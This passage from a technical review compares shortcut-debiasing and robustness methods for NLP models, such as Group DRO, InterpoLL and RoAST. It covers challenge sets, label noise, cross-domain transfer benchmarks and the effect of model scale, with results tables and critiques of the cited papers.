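|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.3 | 35.6 | 85.2 | 63.5 | 53.8 |
| Product of experts | 69.5 | 53.1 | 83.8 | 69.6 | 52.9 |
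| JTT | 76.1 | 55.6 | 83.9 | 69.9 | 52.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 76.3 | 55.9 | 84.2 | 67.2 | 53.4 |
| Group DRO | 76.2 | 57.3 | 82.1 | 69.5 | 53.3 |
| DFR | 76.3 | 56.9 | 83.7 | 69.8 | 53.4 |
| InterpoLL | 78.8 | 61.2 | 84.7 | 73.9 | 55.2 |

On CivilComments, Group DRO raised minority accuracy by 6.0 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.1. On FDCL18, it raised minority accuracy by 21.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 5.1. Some loss of average accuracy is unavoidable because most examples belong to the majority, where a model that stops using the shortcut gets fewer answers right. The size of the loss varies widely, however. On FDCL18, the product of experts lowered average accuracy by 11.8 points and raised minority accuracy by less than Group DRO did.

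If the gains on CivilComments are measured with the *WILDS* score, which is the lowest accuracy in any group, they can't come from giving every comment the same label, because a model that called every comment non-toxic would score zero. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that the sixteen groups overlap. A comment about Muslim women counts towards both "Muslim" and "female", so giving one group more weight also changes the weight of others.

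On Amazon reviews, Group DRO scored 53.3% and ERM 53.8%, a difference smaller than the 0.8-point variation between ERM's runs. All the other defences except InterpoLL also scored slightly below ERM. The contrast with CivilComments has more to do with what the groups represent than with the difference between toxicity and sentiment. In CivilComments, the minority examples share a misleading cue, such as the word "Muslim", so giving them more weight makes the cue less useful. The groups in the Amazon data are reviewers, and those with low accuracy have no misleading cue in common.

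A model's accuracy on one reviewer's reviews may be low simply because star ratings are hard to infer from text. For example, one customer might give five stars to a kettle that "works fine" while another gives it four. The test reviewers don't appear in the training data, so a model can't learn their habits, and giving more weight to unusual reviewers in training may only teach it habits that nobody else shares. This explanation also fits the tests by Ravuru and Srivastava, who found no common cue that models were using on two sentiment datasets.

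InterpoLL's gain of 1.4 points on Amazon is therefore harder to explain as the removal of a shortcut. Plain mixup scored 52.4% on Amazon, and LISA, another blending method that uses group labels to pair examples, scored 53.9%. On CivilComments, which has a known cue, mixup reached 66.9%, LISA 70.7% and InterpoLL 73.9%, so choosing the pairs carefully mattered more there than on Amazon.

### Does the model still encode the shortcut?

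A model can improve on a challenge set without losing the information about the shortcut in its features. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier that receives the frozen features and predicts whether the shortcut is present. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) uses a linear probe and measures both its accuracy and how easily it learns. The second measure is compression:

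$$C=\frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $K$ the number of possible answers and $L_{\text{online}}$ the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers using the probe. The probe trains on the first part of the data and encodes the next part using its predicted probabilities. It then trains on both parts and encodes the one after, and so on. If the features contain nothing useful, the probe saves no bits and $C$ is 1. With two possible answers, a compression of 2.9 means 0.34 bits per answer and 4.5 means 0.22. A higher $C$ means the shortcut is easier to extract.

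Korakakis and colleagues applied this test to their MNLI models. The last column repeats the accuracy on HANS for comparison.

| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 62.4 |
| DFR | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 72.3 |
| Group DRO | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 72.5 |
| Product of experts | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 69.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 71.9 |
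| InterpoLL | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 75.6 |

The table omits JTT because its published values, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for the product of experts, which suggests a copying error. Most of the remaining defences made the shortcuts easier to extract than ERM did. For overlap, the probe's accuracy rose from 86.9% with ERM to 94.1% with confidence regularisation. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same pattern on MNLI, a similar inference dataset and FEVER, where every method it tested except its own made several shortcuts easier to extract.

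Confidence regularisation probably does this because a model must detect overlap to reproduce the softened targets. InterpoLL has the lowest values, but they differ from ERM's by no more than 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. InterpoLL has therefore not erased the shortcut from the features, and at most avoids strengthening it.

DFR improves a model while leaving the shortcut in place. It keeps ERM's encoder, so its values should match ERM's, and they nearly do. Yet it gained 9.9 points on HANS, about the same as Group DRO, which trains the whole model. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports the assumption behind DFR that ERM learns good features and goes wrong mainly in its last layer.

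That assumption does not always hold. *Freeze then Train* (2022) proves that ERM learns the task's features well only when they are much less noisy than the shortcut. In the example with two review sites, the text cue and the planted token were each right 80% of the time overall, so this condition would not be met.

#### What replaces the shortcut

Probes show what information a model contains, but the model may not use that information. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, therefore tested predictions directly. They built six tasks on pairs of texts or number sequences, each with two planted shortcuts. The debiasing method was given information about only one of them. In the test data, the shortcuts were independent of each other and of the correct answer, so the predictions of a model that ignored a shortcut would match it 50% of the time.

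Before debiasing, BERT's predictions agreed with the known cue 85% to 99% of the time. Reweighting examples and the product of experts both reduced this to about 50%. The next table shows how often predictions agreed with the hidden cue after debiasing.

| Task | ERM | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is greater | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 |
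| Which sum is greater | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| Divisibility of a sum | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Logical expressions | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 |

Reweighting and the product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation reduced that reliance in three of the six, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. A challenge set for the known cue would have shown a success in every case. This seriously limits what PAWS and HANS can establish about models trained on real data, where nobody knows all the cues.

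Removing a shortcut also did not ensure that the model learned the task. In a second experiment, the known cue was the only shortcut in the data. On resolving pronouns that require common sense, ERM scored 50.3% on test examples without the cue, and the three debiasing methods scored between 50.0% and 52.8%, although their predictions no longer followed the cue closely. On the much easier task of comparing two numbers, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. Debiasing helped when BERT could learn the task but had relied on the shortcut instead. Word order in QQP seems to lie between these extremes, since BERT can learn it from thousands of PAWS pairs but hardly does so from 247.

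Korakakis and colleagues tested InterpoLL's behaviour more simply by adding a label to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In the training data, this label was correct with probability $p$ and random otherwise, while in the test data it was always random. With $p=0.2$, ERM scored 80.1% and InterpoLL 80.3%. With $p=0.8$, ERM fell to 55.9% and InterpoLL only to 72.9%. InterpoLL therefore reduced reliance on an obvious cue, although natural shortcuts remained about as easy to extract from its features as from ERM's.

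### Label noise

Korakakis and colleagues added 5% synthetic label noise to the training data and repeated part of their comparison to test how the methods perform when some labels are wrong.

| Method | MNLI (ID) | HANS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.8 | 38.1 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| Group DRO | 35.9 | 34.7 | 39.5 | 37.7 |
| JTT | 36.9 | 33.4 | 38.9 | 36.4 |
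| InterpoLL | 64.8 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 61.3 |

Group DRO and JTT did worse than ERM, as expected of methods that give extra weight to hard examples. ERM's own drop is much harder to explain, because random errors in 5% of the labels do not normally have such a large effect. Its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on MNLI, and its average of 44.3% on CivilComments, which has two classes, is below random guessing. IRM showed no such collapse when Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, although they used a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, which is less able to memorise wrong labels than a fully fine-tuned BERT.

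Korakakis and colleagues don't explain how they chose which labels to change, and systematic errors could do more damage than random ones. ERM's collapse could also be due to a failure in training. InterpoLL also lost 20 points on MNLI. Until another group reproduces ERM's collapse, InterpoLL's 23-point lead on MNLI is poor evidence of how it would handle the errors in an ordinary dataset.

Ravichander and colleagues found a more gradual effect on their synonym task, where they varied the noise from 10% to 50%. As the noise increased, models trained with ERM or confidence regularisation relied more on the known cue, while models trained with the other methods relied more on the hidden one. Noise makes the text a less reliable guide to the label, so any shortcut still available becomes relatively more useful.

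## Transfer to new datasets and domains in sentiment analysis and paraphrase identification

Transfer tests measure how much a defence helps when nobody knows how the new data will differ from the training data, as when a developer trains a model on film reviews and uses it on restaurant reviews. In a challenge set, by contrast, the designers make sure that a particular shortcut fails. The comparisons below date from 2021 to 2025, and nearly all use models with fewer than a billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

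### Regularisers trained on SST-2

Kim and colleagues compared RoAST with 12 existing methods. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, on the film-review sentences of SST-2, using three random seeds per method. They then tested the models on reviews from Yelp, Amazon and IMDB, on IMDB reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, and on lines of poetry.

They also measured accuracy on five adversarial datasets. Two come from TextFooler, a program that replaces words until a model changes its answer. Two more are the rounds of DynaSent, the first containing naturally occurring sentences that are hard for models and the second containing sentences that people wrote to fool a model. The fifth is AdvGLUE, which combines many kinds of attack.

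The table gives accuracy in percent. The "without poems" column is the average over the four review datasets, calculated from the separate scores.

| Method | Five new datasets | Without poems | Adversarial average | TextFooler against RoBERTa | DynaSent, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.79 | 92.74 | 66.30 | 45.87 | 78.19 |
| Dropping random words | 89.95 | 91.85 | 69.46 | 60.50 | 76.34 |
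| R-Drop | 91.75 | 92.64 | 69.00 | 58.16 | 77.85 |
| HiddenCut (drops stretches of features) | 91.14 | 92.48 | 70.32 | 60.88 | 76.33 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 91.92 | 92.43 | 65.47 | 53.26 | 75.30 |
| Adversarial embeddings | 91.75 | 92.71 | 69.90 | 61.03 | 77.23 |
| FreeLB | 91.94 | 92.69 | 70.06 | 57.92 | 77.94 |
| SMART | 91.49 | 92.10 | 70.09 | 65.31 | 75.82 |
| RIFT (keeps pretrained features) | 89.55 | 91.49 | 70.67 | 67.35 | 74.35 |
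| R3F | 91.79 | 92.43 | 69.13 | 58.94 | 77.04 |
| Child-Tuning | 91.75 | 93.12 | 69.54 | 54.86 | 79.57 |
| RecAdam | 92.15 | 93.30 | 70.86 | 55.64 | 80.75 |
| LP-FT | 91.85 | 93.00 | 72.48 | 57.82 | 81.92 |
| RoAST | 92.38 | 93.21 | 72.57 | 61.18 | 79.79 |

RoAST had the highest average score on the five new datasets, but it was only 0.59 points above plain fine-tuning. Eight of the other 12 methods scored no higher than plain fine-tuning. The poetry set contains only 359 examples but counts for a fifth of each average. RIFT and word dropping each lost about six points on the poems, which accounts for more than half of their overall loss.

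With the poems excluded, only RecAdam, RoAST, Child-Tuning and LP-FT score above plain fine-tuning. They are also the only methods that beat it on either round of DynaSent. All four limit how far training moves the pretrained weights. But limiting change does not always help. SMART limits changes in the model's predictions and RIFT limits changes in its features, and both do worse than plain fine-tuning on the review datasets.

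Other experiments by Kim and colleagues also suggest that preserving the pretrained weights matters more for transfer than perturbing the input. Adversarial perturbation alone gave 91.75% on the five datasets, while updating only the important weights, without perturbation, gave 91.99%. It mattered little which weights RoAST updated, since choosing them at random gave 92.25% and favouring the least important ones gave 91.97%. Long training at a constant learning rate also hurt plain fine-tuning, which fell to 90.66% after 20 epochs and 87.52% after 100.

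A model that stays close to its pretrained weights may retain more knowledge of the language of restaurant and product reviews, which SST-2 does not cover, so these gains need not come from removing shortcuts.

#### Larger gains on adversarial text

Adversarial accuracy rose much more than transfer accuracy. Every method except sharpness-aware minimisation gained 2.7 to 6.3 points. But about half of RoAST's 6.3-point gain comes from the 686 TextFooler examples, which were made by attacking a RoBERTa model fine-tuned in the standard way. A second model trained in the same way is likely to make the same mistakes, so almost any change to training should help on these examples. AdvGLUE, with only 148 examples, contributes another 1.8 points. RoAST gained 1.6 points on each round of DynaSent.

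Greater resistance to word replacement can come with lower accuracy on naturally difficult sentences. RIFT had the highest score on the TextFooler examples for RoBERTa and the lowest on the first round of DynaSent. Kim and colleagues also tried perturbing the words themselves instead of their embeddings, which raised the adversarial average to 70.37% but lowered accuracy on the five new datasets to 90.86%.

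Their summary score hides this contrast. For each of five measures, it divides the improvement over plain fine-tuning by the largest improvement possible:

$$\Delta_s=\frac{s-s_{\text{plain}}}{s_{\text{best possible}}-s_{\text{plain}}}$$

The five measures are in-distribution accuracy, transfer accuracy, adversarial accuracy, calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy) and the ability to recognise unrelated text. RoAST improves them by an average of 18.39%. Transfer accuracy improves least, by 7%, while the other four improve by 16% to 27%.

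#### Entailment and other pretrained models

RoAST also does better on the summary score for entailment, although its transfer accuracy was lower than that of plain fine-tuning. After training on MNLI and testing on seven other datasets, RoAST averaged 63.95% and plain fine-tuning 64.31%. Only RecAdam (65.04%), FreeLB (64.94%) and LP-FT (64.70%) beat plain fine-tuning, by margins close to the variation between seeds. On HANS, one of the seven datasets, RoAST scored 75.8% and plain fine-tuning 75.7%. This is unsurprising, because a penalty on small changes to the embeddings does little to stop a model relying on word overlap, although FreeLB, which also perturbs embeddings, reached 79.5%.

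Kim and colleagues suggest that regularisation helps more in sentiment analysis because the task is easier and SST-2 is much smaller than MNLI, so a large model overfits more easily.

The gain on sentiment also depends on the pretrained model. RoAST raised transfer accuracy by 3.7 points for ALBERT, which had the lowest score of the six main models under plain fine-tuning, and by 1.4 points for DeBERTa. It made almost no difference for ELECTRA and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for XLNet, 0.4 for BERT-large and 2.4 for GPT2-large. Kim and colleagues selected the settings for RoBERTa and reused them on the other main models, so separate tuning might have changed some of these results.

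### Five methods on the BOSS benchmark

Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews are similar, so transfer between them leaves little room for improvement. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced BOSS in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* to provide harder shifts. For sentiment, they train a model on Amazon reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative and test it on DynaSent, tweets from SemEval and film-review sentences from SST.

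They tested FreeLB, focal loss, label smoothing, EDA and an ensemble. EDA makes extra training examples by randomly replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words. The ensemble trains the main model alongside a biased helper model, much like a product of experts.

| Method | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 57.5 |
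| EDA | 91.7 | 46.4 | 48.0 | 75.8 | 56.7 |
| FreeLB | 91.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 76.7 | 57.5 |
| Focal loss | 91.0 | 46.2 | 50.1 | 76.8 | 57.7 |
| Label smoothing | 90.2 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 76.2 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble | 50.7 | 41.8 | 55.0 | 63.4 | 53.4 |

Focal loss has the highest average, only 0.2 points above plain fine-tuning. EDA, FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing all improved accuracy on SST, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. But SST has 1,067 test sentences, so the standard error is about 1.3 points. Most of these methods also lost accuracy on at least one of the other two datasets.

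The ensemble lost 40 points on Amazon itself. A likely reason is that the helper could already predict sentiment from words such as "excellent", which left the main model little to learn.

FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing did not bring large gains on the harder test data for other tasks either. On two of the three new inference datasets, all three methods stayed within half a point of plain fine-tuning. On the third, ContractNLI, they raised accuracy from 37.1% to between 39.3% and 40.9%. Even these improved scores are poor, because two models without any fine-tuning both scored exactly 46.29% there, probably by giving the same answer every time.

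The figures come from the first version of the paper, dated June 2023, and they contain several inconsistencies:

- The text states that the sentiment models are T5-base, but the scores for plain fine-tuning are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for the larger T5-large. If only the plain model was T5-large, the comparison is unfair to the other methods.
- EDA's four toxicity scores are identical to those for plain fine-tuning.
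- The ensemble has the same score, 17.79%, on two different inference datasets.
- On AdvCivil, a set of attacked toxic comments, plain fine-tuning scores 57.47% in one table and 50.67% in another that is supposed to repeat it.

The last discrepancy is larger than the best gain in toxicity detection, FreeLB's 6.1-point improvement in accuracy on AdvCivil. These errors make the exact differences unreliable, but the results still broadly agree with Kim and colleagues, who also found the clearest improvements on text built to attack a model.

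### Training on several sentiment domains

Regularisers trained on SST-2 alone have no information about how reviews differ between sources, whereas domain generalisation algorithms do if their training data come from several sources. *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six such algorithms with BERT, along with a new one of its own, training on three domains and testing on a fourth in every combination.

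One set of experiments used Amazon reviews of four kinds of product: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The other used reviews of airlines, Amazon products, films on IMDB and restaurants on Yelp. Each domain had 2,000 reviews, half of them positive.

| Method | Four Amazon domains | Four mixed sources | Airline | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.53 | 88.16 | 82.02 | 94.85 |
| DANN | 89.58 | 88.19 | 82.62 | 93.80 |
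| Mixup | 88.89 | 88.71 | 82.67 | 94.65 |
| Group DRO | 89.56 | 88.48 | 83.17 | 94.15 |
| IRM | 89.60 | 88.51 | 83.32 | 92.75 |
| V-REx | 89.71 | 88.59 | 83.37 | 94.20 |
| EQRM | 89.90 | 88.69 | 83.47 | 94.35 |
| Causal adjustment | 90.81 | 90.03 | 85.81 | 95.20 |

EQRM is a relative of V-REx that aims for a low loss in most domains instead of penalising the variance between them. It did best of the six existing algorithms on the Amazon domains, averaging 0.37 points above ERM. With 2,000 test reviews per domain, the standard error of this average is about 0.3 points, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between seeds. IRM gained 0.07 points on the Amazon domains, compared with up to 58 points on planted tokens.

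On the mixed sources, the overall gains over ERM were slightly larger, between 0.03 and 0.55 points. Every existing algorithm beat ERM on airline reviews, where accuracy was lowest, but did worse on Yelp, where ERM already scored 94.85% and IRM scored 2.1 points less. Giving up cues that vary between sources might help on an unusual source and hurt on a familiar one, although one run on four sources isn't enough evidence to establish this.

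Product categories may also be poor environments for removing shortcuts. IRM and V-REx need a shortcut's reliability to vary between environments, but this can't be compared for a brand name that occurs only in kitchen reviews. Group DRO treats the product categories as groups here, so it only gives more weight to the hardest category. Wang and colleagues also describe the environments for IRM as "randomly partitioned". If they mean this literally, the shortcut's reliability would have barely differed between environments, leaving IRM almost no variation to use.

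#### The causal adjustment method

Wang and colleagues' method gained 1.3 points over ERM on the Amazon domains and 1.9 on the mixed sources. It is based on the observation that some sentiment words change meaning with the product. "Hot" is good for pizza and bad for a processor, so a model should take a word's domain into account instead of ignoring all words whose meaning varies.

BERT's output therefore goes through two small networks. One learns domain-specific features, from which a classifier must recognise the domain. The other is supposed to learn features $M$ that are the same everywhere. The sentiment prediction uses the sum of the two. To keep $M$ free of information about the domain $D$, the method compares an ordinary prediction from $M$ with one that averages over the domains:

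$$P(Y\mid M)=\sum_d P(Y\mid M,d)\,P(d\mid M),\qquad P(Y\mid do(M))=\sum_d P(Y\mid M,d)\,P(d)$$

If $M$ is independent of the domain $d$, then $P(d\mid M)=P(d)$ and the two predictions agree. The training loss penalises the squared difference between the two predictions' losses.

This condition has the same weakness as DANN and CORAL. In the example with two review sites, the token "sun" would meet the condition because it is equally common on both.

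The source of the gain is also unclear. Average accuracy on the Amazon domains was 89.1% without the losses for invariant features and 89.7% without the losses for domain-specific features. Both figures are close to ERM's 89.5%, so neither set of losses helps much without the other.

Wang and colleagues also trained on all four Amazon domains and tested on 13 other product categories, and their method beat ERM on every one. Accuracy rose from 91.59% to 93.20% on musical instruments and from 87.76% to 93.88% on tools and hardware. However, the published scores for tools and hardware are all consistent with a test set of only 98 reviews, which would make the gain six reviews.

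They also tested ChatGPT with three labelled examples and no fine-tuning. It scored 93.86% on books, compared with 90.20% for their method, but was slightly behind on instruments and tools. By early 2024, a general-purpose model had roughly matched specialised training on this task.

### Paraphrases from unfamiliar sources

In paraphrase identification, transfer causes a much larger loss of accuracy. Shen and Lam (2021), in *Towards Domain-Generalizable Paraphrase Identification by Avoiding the Shortcut Learning*, used sentence pairs from news articles, Twitter, Quora and definitions of computer science terms. They trained on three of these sources and tested on the fourth. The test sets contain equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

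Shen and Lam's two models, DecAtt and BiMPM, predate BERT and start from fixed word vectors. Like most classifiers, they combine the features of all the words into a single vector before predicting the label. Shen and Lam suspect that this step encourages shortcuts, because the network can discard most words once a few cue words are enough to predict the training labels.

They replace the final layer with one that must account for every word. It gives each word a vector and an importance weight, and computes how far the weight in one sentence must "travel" to match the other:

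$$D=\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}P_{ij}$$

The cost $c_{ij}$ is small if word $i$ of the first sentence and word $j$ of the second have similar vectors. $P_{ij}$ is the weight moved between them, and each word must send or receive exactly its own weight. Training pushes $e^{-D}$ towards 1 for paraphrases and 0 for other pairs.

Suppose a model compares "cheap flights" with "inexpensive flights" and gives every word a weight of 0.5. If the cost is 0 for the repeated word and 0.2 for matching "cheap" with "inexpensive", then $D=0.1$ and the output is 0.90. For "cheap flights" and "cheap hotels", the network could put a weight of 0.9 on the nouns. If matching those nouns has a cost of 0.8, then $D=0.72$ and the output falls to 0.49. The network can therefore learn to emphasise the words that differ.

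This table shows the accuracy of both models with and without the new layer. The in-domain columns show accuracy on new pairs from the three training sources, averaged over the four experiments.

| Test source | DecAtt | DecAtt, new layer | BiMPM | BiMPM, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 58.3 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| Quora | 50.4 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 61.9 |
| Twitter | 56.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
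| News | 52.9 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 64.5 |
| Average, unseen source | 54.5 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| Average, in-domain | 60.2 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 68.9 |

The layer improved accuracy on unseen sources by 6.3 points for DecAtt and 5.2 for BiMPM. These gains are large compared with those in sentiment analysis, but the models started close to chance. DecAtt's in-domain accuracy rose by almost as much, 5.5 points, so the layer mainly improved the model overall rather than its transfer. The BiMPM result is stronger evidence of improved transfer, because in-domain accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. However, more than half of BiMPM's total gain comes from news, where the test set has 600 pairs and the accuracy has a standard error of about two points.

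Even the improved models transferred badly. None of the models reached an F1 score of 66.7% on an unseen source, which is the score a program would get on the balanced test sets by always answering "same".

Shen and Lam attribute the original failures to cue words but don't test this directly. The new layer does not automatically fix the word-overlap shortcut. If a word's vector doesn't depend on its position, the distance between "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" is zero. The layer helped least with computer science, where two definitions can share most of their technical terms and still mean different things. In one pair, the difference is whether a problem's data or only its coefficients change, which is hard to recognise without some knowledge of the subject.

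### Shortcut defences on GLUE-X

These experiments don't show whether a method that succeeds on PAWS or HANS also transfers better. Korakakis and colleagues tested this with GLUE-X (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that keeps GLUE's training sets but replaces the test data. Models trained on SST-2 are tested on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart. Those trained on QQP are tested on pairs from Twitter and from MRPC, a collection of news sentences, while those trained on MRPC are tested on QQP and Twitter.

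GLUE-X does not identify minority examples, so Korakakis and colleagues included only methods that don't need this information. These were InterpoLL, Minimax, Weak-learn and RNF. In Minimax, a second network learns to give more weight to examples on which the main model does poorly. Weak-learn combines the main model with a small general-purpose helper model in a product of experts. RNF trains the classifier on averaged features from examples that share a label but differ in the suspected shortcut.

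The challenge-set column averages accuracy on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS. The GLUE-X column averages six tasks, including the three shown separately. The last row gives plain BERT-base results from the GLUE-X paper, averaged over the same six tasks.

| Method | Challenge sets | GLUE-X | SST-2 | QQP | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.7 | 69.3 | 87.2 | 66.5 | 58.4 |
| RNF | 61.2 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 66.8 | 58.4 |
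| Weak-learn | 62.4 | 69.5 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 58.6 |
| Minimax | 62.9 | 69.9 | 88.1 | 67.5 | 58.8 |
| InterpoLL | 67.1 | 72.4 | 90.1 | 69.8 | 60.9 |
| ERM, from Yang and colleagues | – | 71.2 | 89.4 | 67.5 | 61.8 |

RNF, Weak-learn and Minimax gained 10.5 to 12.2 points on the challenge sets, but only 0.1 to 0.6 points on GLUE-X. Plain mixup similarly gained 6.9 points on HANS but only 0.1 on GLUE-X. RNF, Weak-learn and Minimax all scored slightly below ERM on RTE, a small entailment dataset in GLUE-X, even though HANS is one of RTE's two test sets.

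InterpoLL's 3.1-point gain is much larger, but it depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base in the ordinary way and got 71.2% on the same six tasks, 1.9 points more than the ERM baseline of Korakakis and colleagues. Against that figure, InterpoLL's lead shrinks to about 1.1 points, and the other three methods fall behind ordinary training, which also beats InterpoLL on MRPC.

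The two studies may not be fully comparable, because Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings by grid search and averaged accuracy with F1 on the paraphrase tasks, which Korakakis and colleagues may not have done. But the two baselines still differ by 1.8 points on the four tasks scored by accuracy alone. Choosing better settings for ordinary fine-tuning may therefore improve results more than most of these defences do.

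Changing the pretrained model also helps more. Yang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base scored 3.4 points higher than BERT-base, a model of about the same size, after training on either SST-2 or QQP. They also found that LP-FT with RoBERTa-base on MNLI improved transfer only slightly over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why gains shrink outside challenge sets

The simplest explanation is that shortcuts give wrong answers less often in ordinary data. Suppose a defence raises accuracy by 20 points on examples where the shortcut misleads and lowers it by 1 point on all others. In a challenge set where half of the examples are misleading, the overall gain is

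$$0.5\times20-0.5\times1=9.5\text{ points}$$

If the shortcut misleads in only 5% of a new dataset, the gain is

$$0.05\times20-0.95\times1=0.05\text{ points}$$

These invented numbers roughly reproduce the contrast between HANS and GLUE-X. The model changes in the same way in both cases, and only the mix of test examples differs.

In natural language inference, the shortcuts probably still work on several of the new datasets. GLUE-X tests MNLI models partly on other genres of MNLI and on SNLI, whose hypotheses also come from crowd workers, so a model trained not to use the negation shortcut may lose a useful cue. A paraphrase model trained not to use word overlap may lose one too, since ordinary datasets contain few pairs like those in PAWS.

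Another limit of sentiment analysis is that little accuracy is left to gain. Yang and colleagues gave people instructions and a few examples from the training dataset, then asked them to label 1,000 examples from each new dataset. People agreed with the labels on 92.4% of the sentiment examples, compared with 89.4% for BERT-base. ELECTRA-large reached 94.7%, so models can exceed the human figure, but at such levels many of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous reviews.

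Paraphrase identification has more room for improvement. People scored 78.5% after seeing examples from QQP, and BERT-base scored 67.5%. If the human figures for paraphrases, which the paper describes as provisional, are roughly right, even people fall more than a fifth short of a perfect score, probably because the datasets define paraphrase differently. Two news sentences can count as paraphrases even if one contains an extra detail, but two questions that differ in one detail may need different answers. A model cannot learn the labelling rules of an unseen dataset from a defence against shortcuts.

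Transfer accuracy may also miss changes in which cues a model uses. Yang and colleagues asked people to mark the words that justify the sentiment of reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, then compared these words with the phrases whose removal most affected each model. The overlap, measured by F1, was lowest for RoBERTa-large, at 11.5%, although its transfer accuracy was 93.1%. ELECTRA-small had the highest overlap, 20.5%, and a transfer accuracy of 89.4%. The measure is imperfect because the output of a model that uses many words may barely change when one phrase is removed. Still, a model can score well on new reviews without relying on the words people consider important.

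These explanations account for the small gains of RNF, Weak-learn and Minimax better than for those of InterpoLL. InterpoLL improves results on all six GLUE-X tasks, including by 2.9 points on SST-2, where the main known shortcuts are individually rare. Blending examples with the same label may therefore regularise the model more generally. Ordinary mixup does not have this effect, so if the gain is real, the choice of examples to blend must matter. Korakakis and colleagues do not report variation between seeds for GLUE-X, and their baseline is low, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain against well-tuned ordinary training.

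## Whether the gains survive in larger models

Nearly all the experiments so far used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and a common view is that these methods are unnecessary for larger ones. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning may matter less for out-of-distribution (OOD) performance once a model has been pretrained on sufficiently varied data.

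Large models may have stopped using shortcuts, and shortcut defences may have stopped helping them, but either could be true without the other. For example, a large model might still rely on word overlap but memorise its training data so well that Group DRO has no effect.

### The early case for scale

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provided some of the early evidence that pretraining makes text models more robust. It compared 13 models on seven datasets, training each model on one source of text and testing it on another. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, lost over 35% of its score on a sentence-similarity task, while RoBERTa's score rose slightly. BERT, trained on the telephone conversations in MNLI, scored 81.4% on new conversations and 82.3% on letters.

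Model size does not explain the differences in robustness, since larger versions of BERT and ALBERT lost as much performance on new data as smaller ones did. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT-large, which has about as many parameters but was pretrained on less text. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some of the weaker models used word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT.

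A larger study, *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023), did find a benefit from size. It covered seven tasks and more than 14,000 combinations of model, training domain and test domain. Larger fine-tuned models lost less accuracy on new domains, especially in classification. Large language models given only a few examples in their prompt did worse than fine-tuned models on the training domain but often beat them on new ones.

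The BOSS benchmark shows how large that advantage could be. Yuan and colleagues compared fine-tuned T5 models with text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model that they prompted with a few examples from the training dataset. The scores are accuracy in percent.

| Test data | T5-large, fine-tuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | 90.9 | 90.6 | 84.6 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 51.1 | 74.9 |
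| SemEval | 49.9 | 50.9 | 68.9 |
| SST | 75.2 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| MNLI (ID) | 89.4 | 90.6 | 71.2 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 44.6 | 55.3 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 65.2 | 53.3 |

The prompted model won on nine of the benchmark's 15 OOD datasets, including all three new sentiment datasets. It led by 27 points on DynaSent, where FreeLB, the best of the five training methods, gained only half a point. Fine-tuning a model four times as large as T5-large added only 1.2 points on average across the three sentiment datasets.

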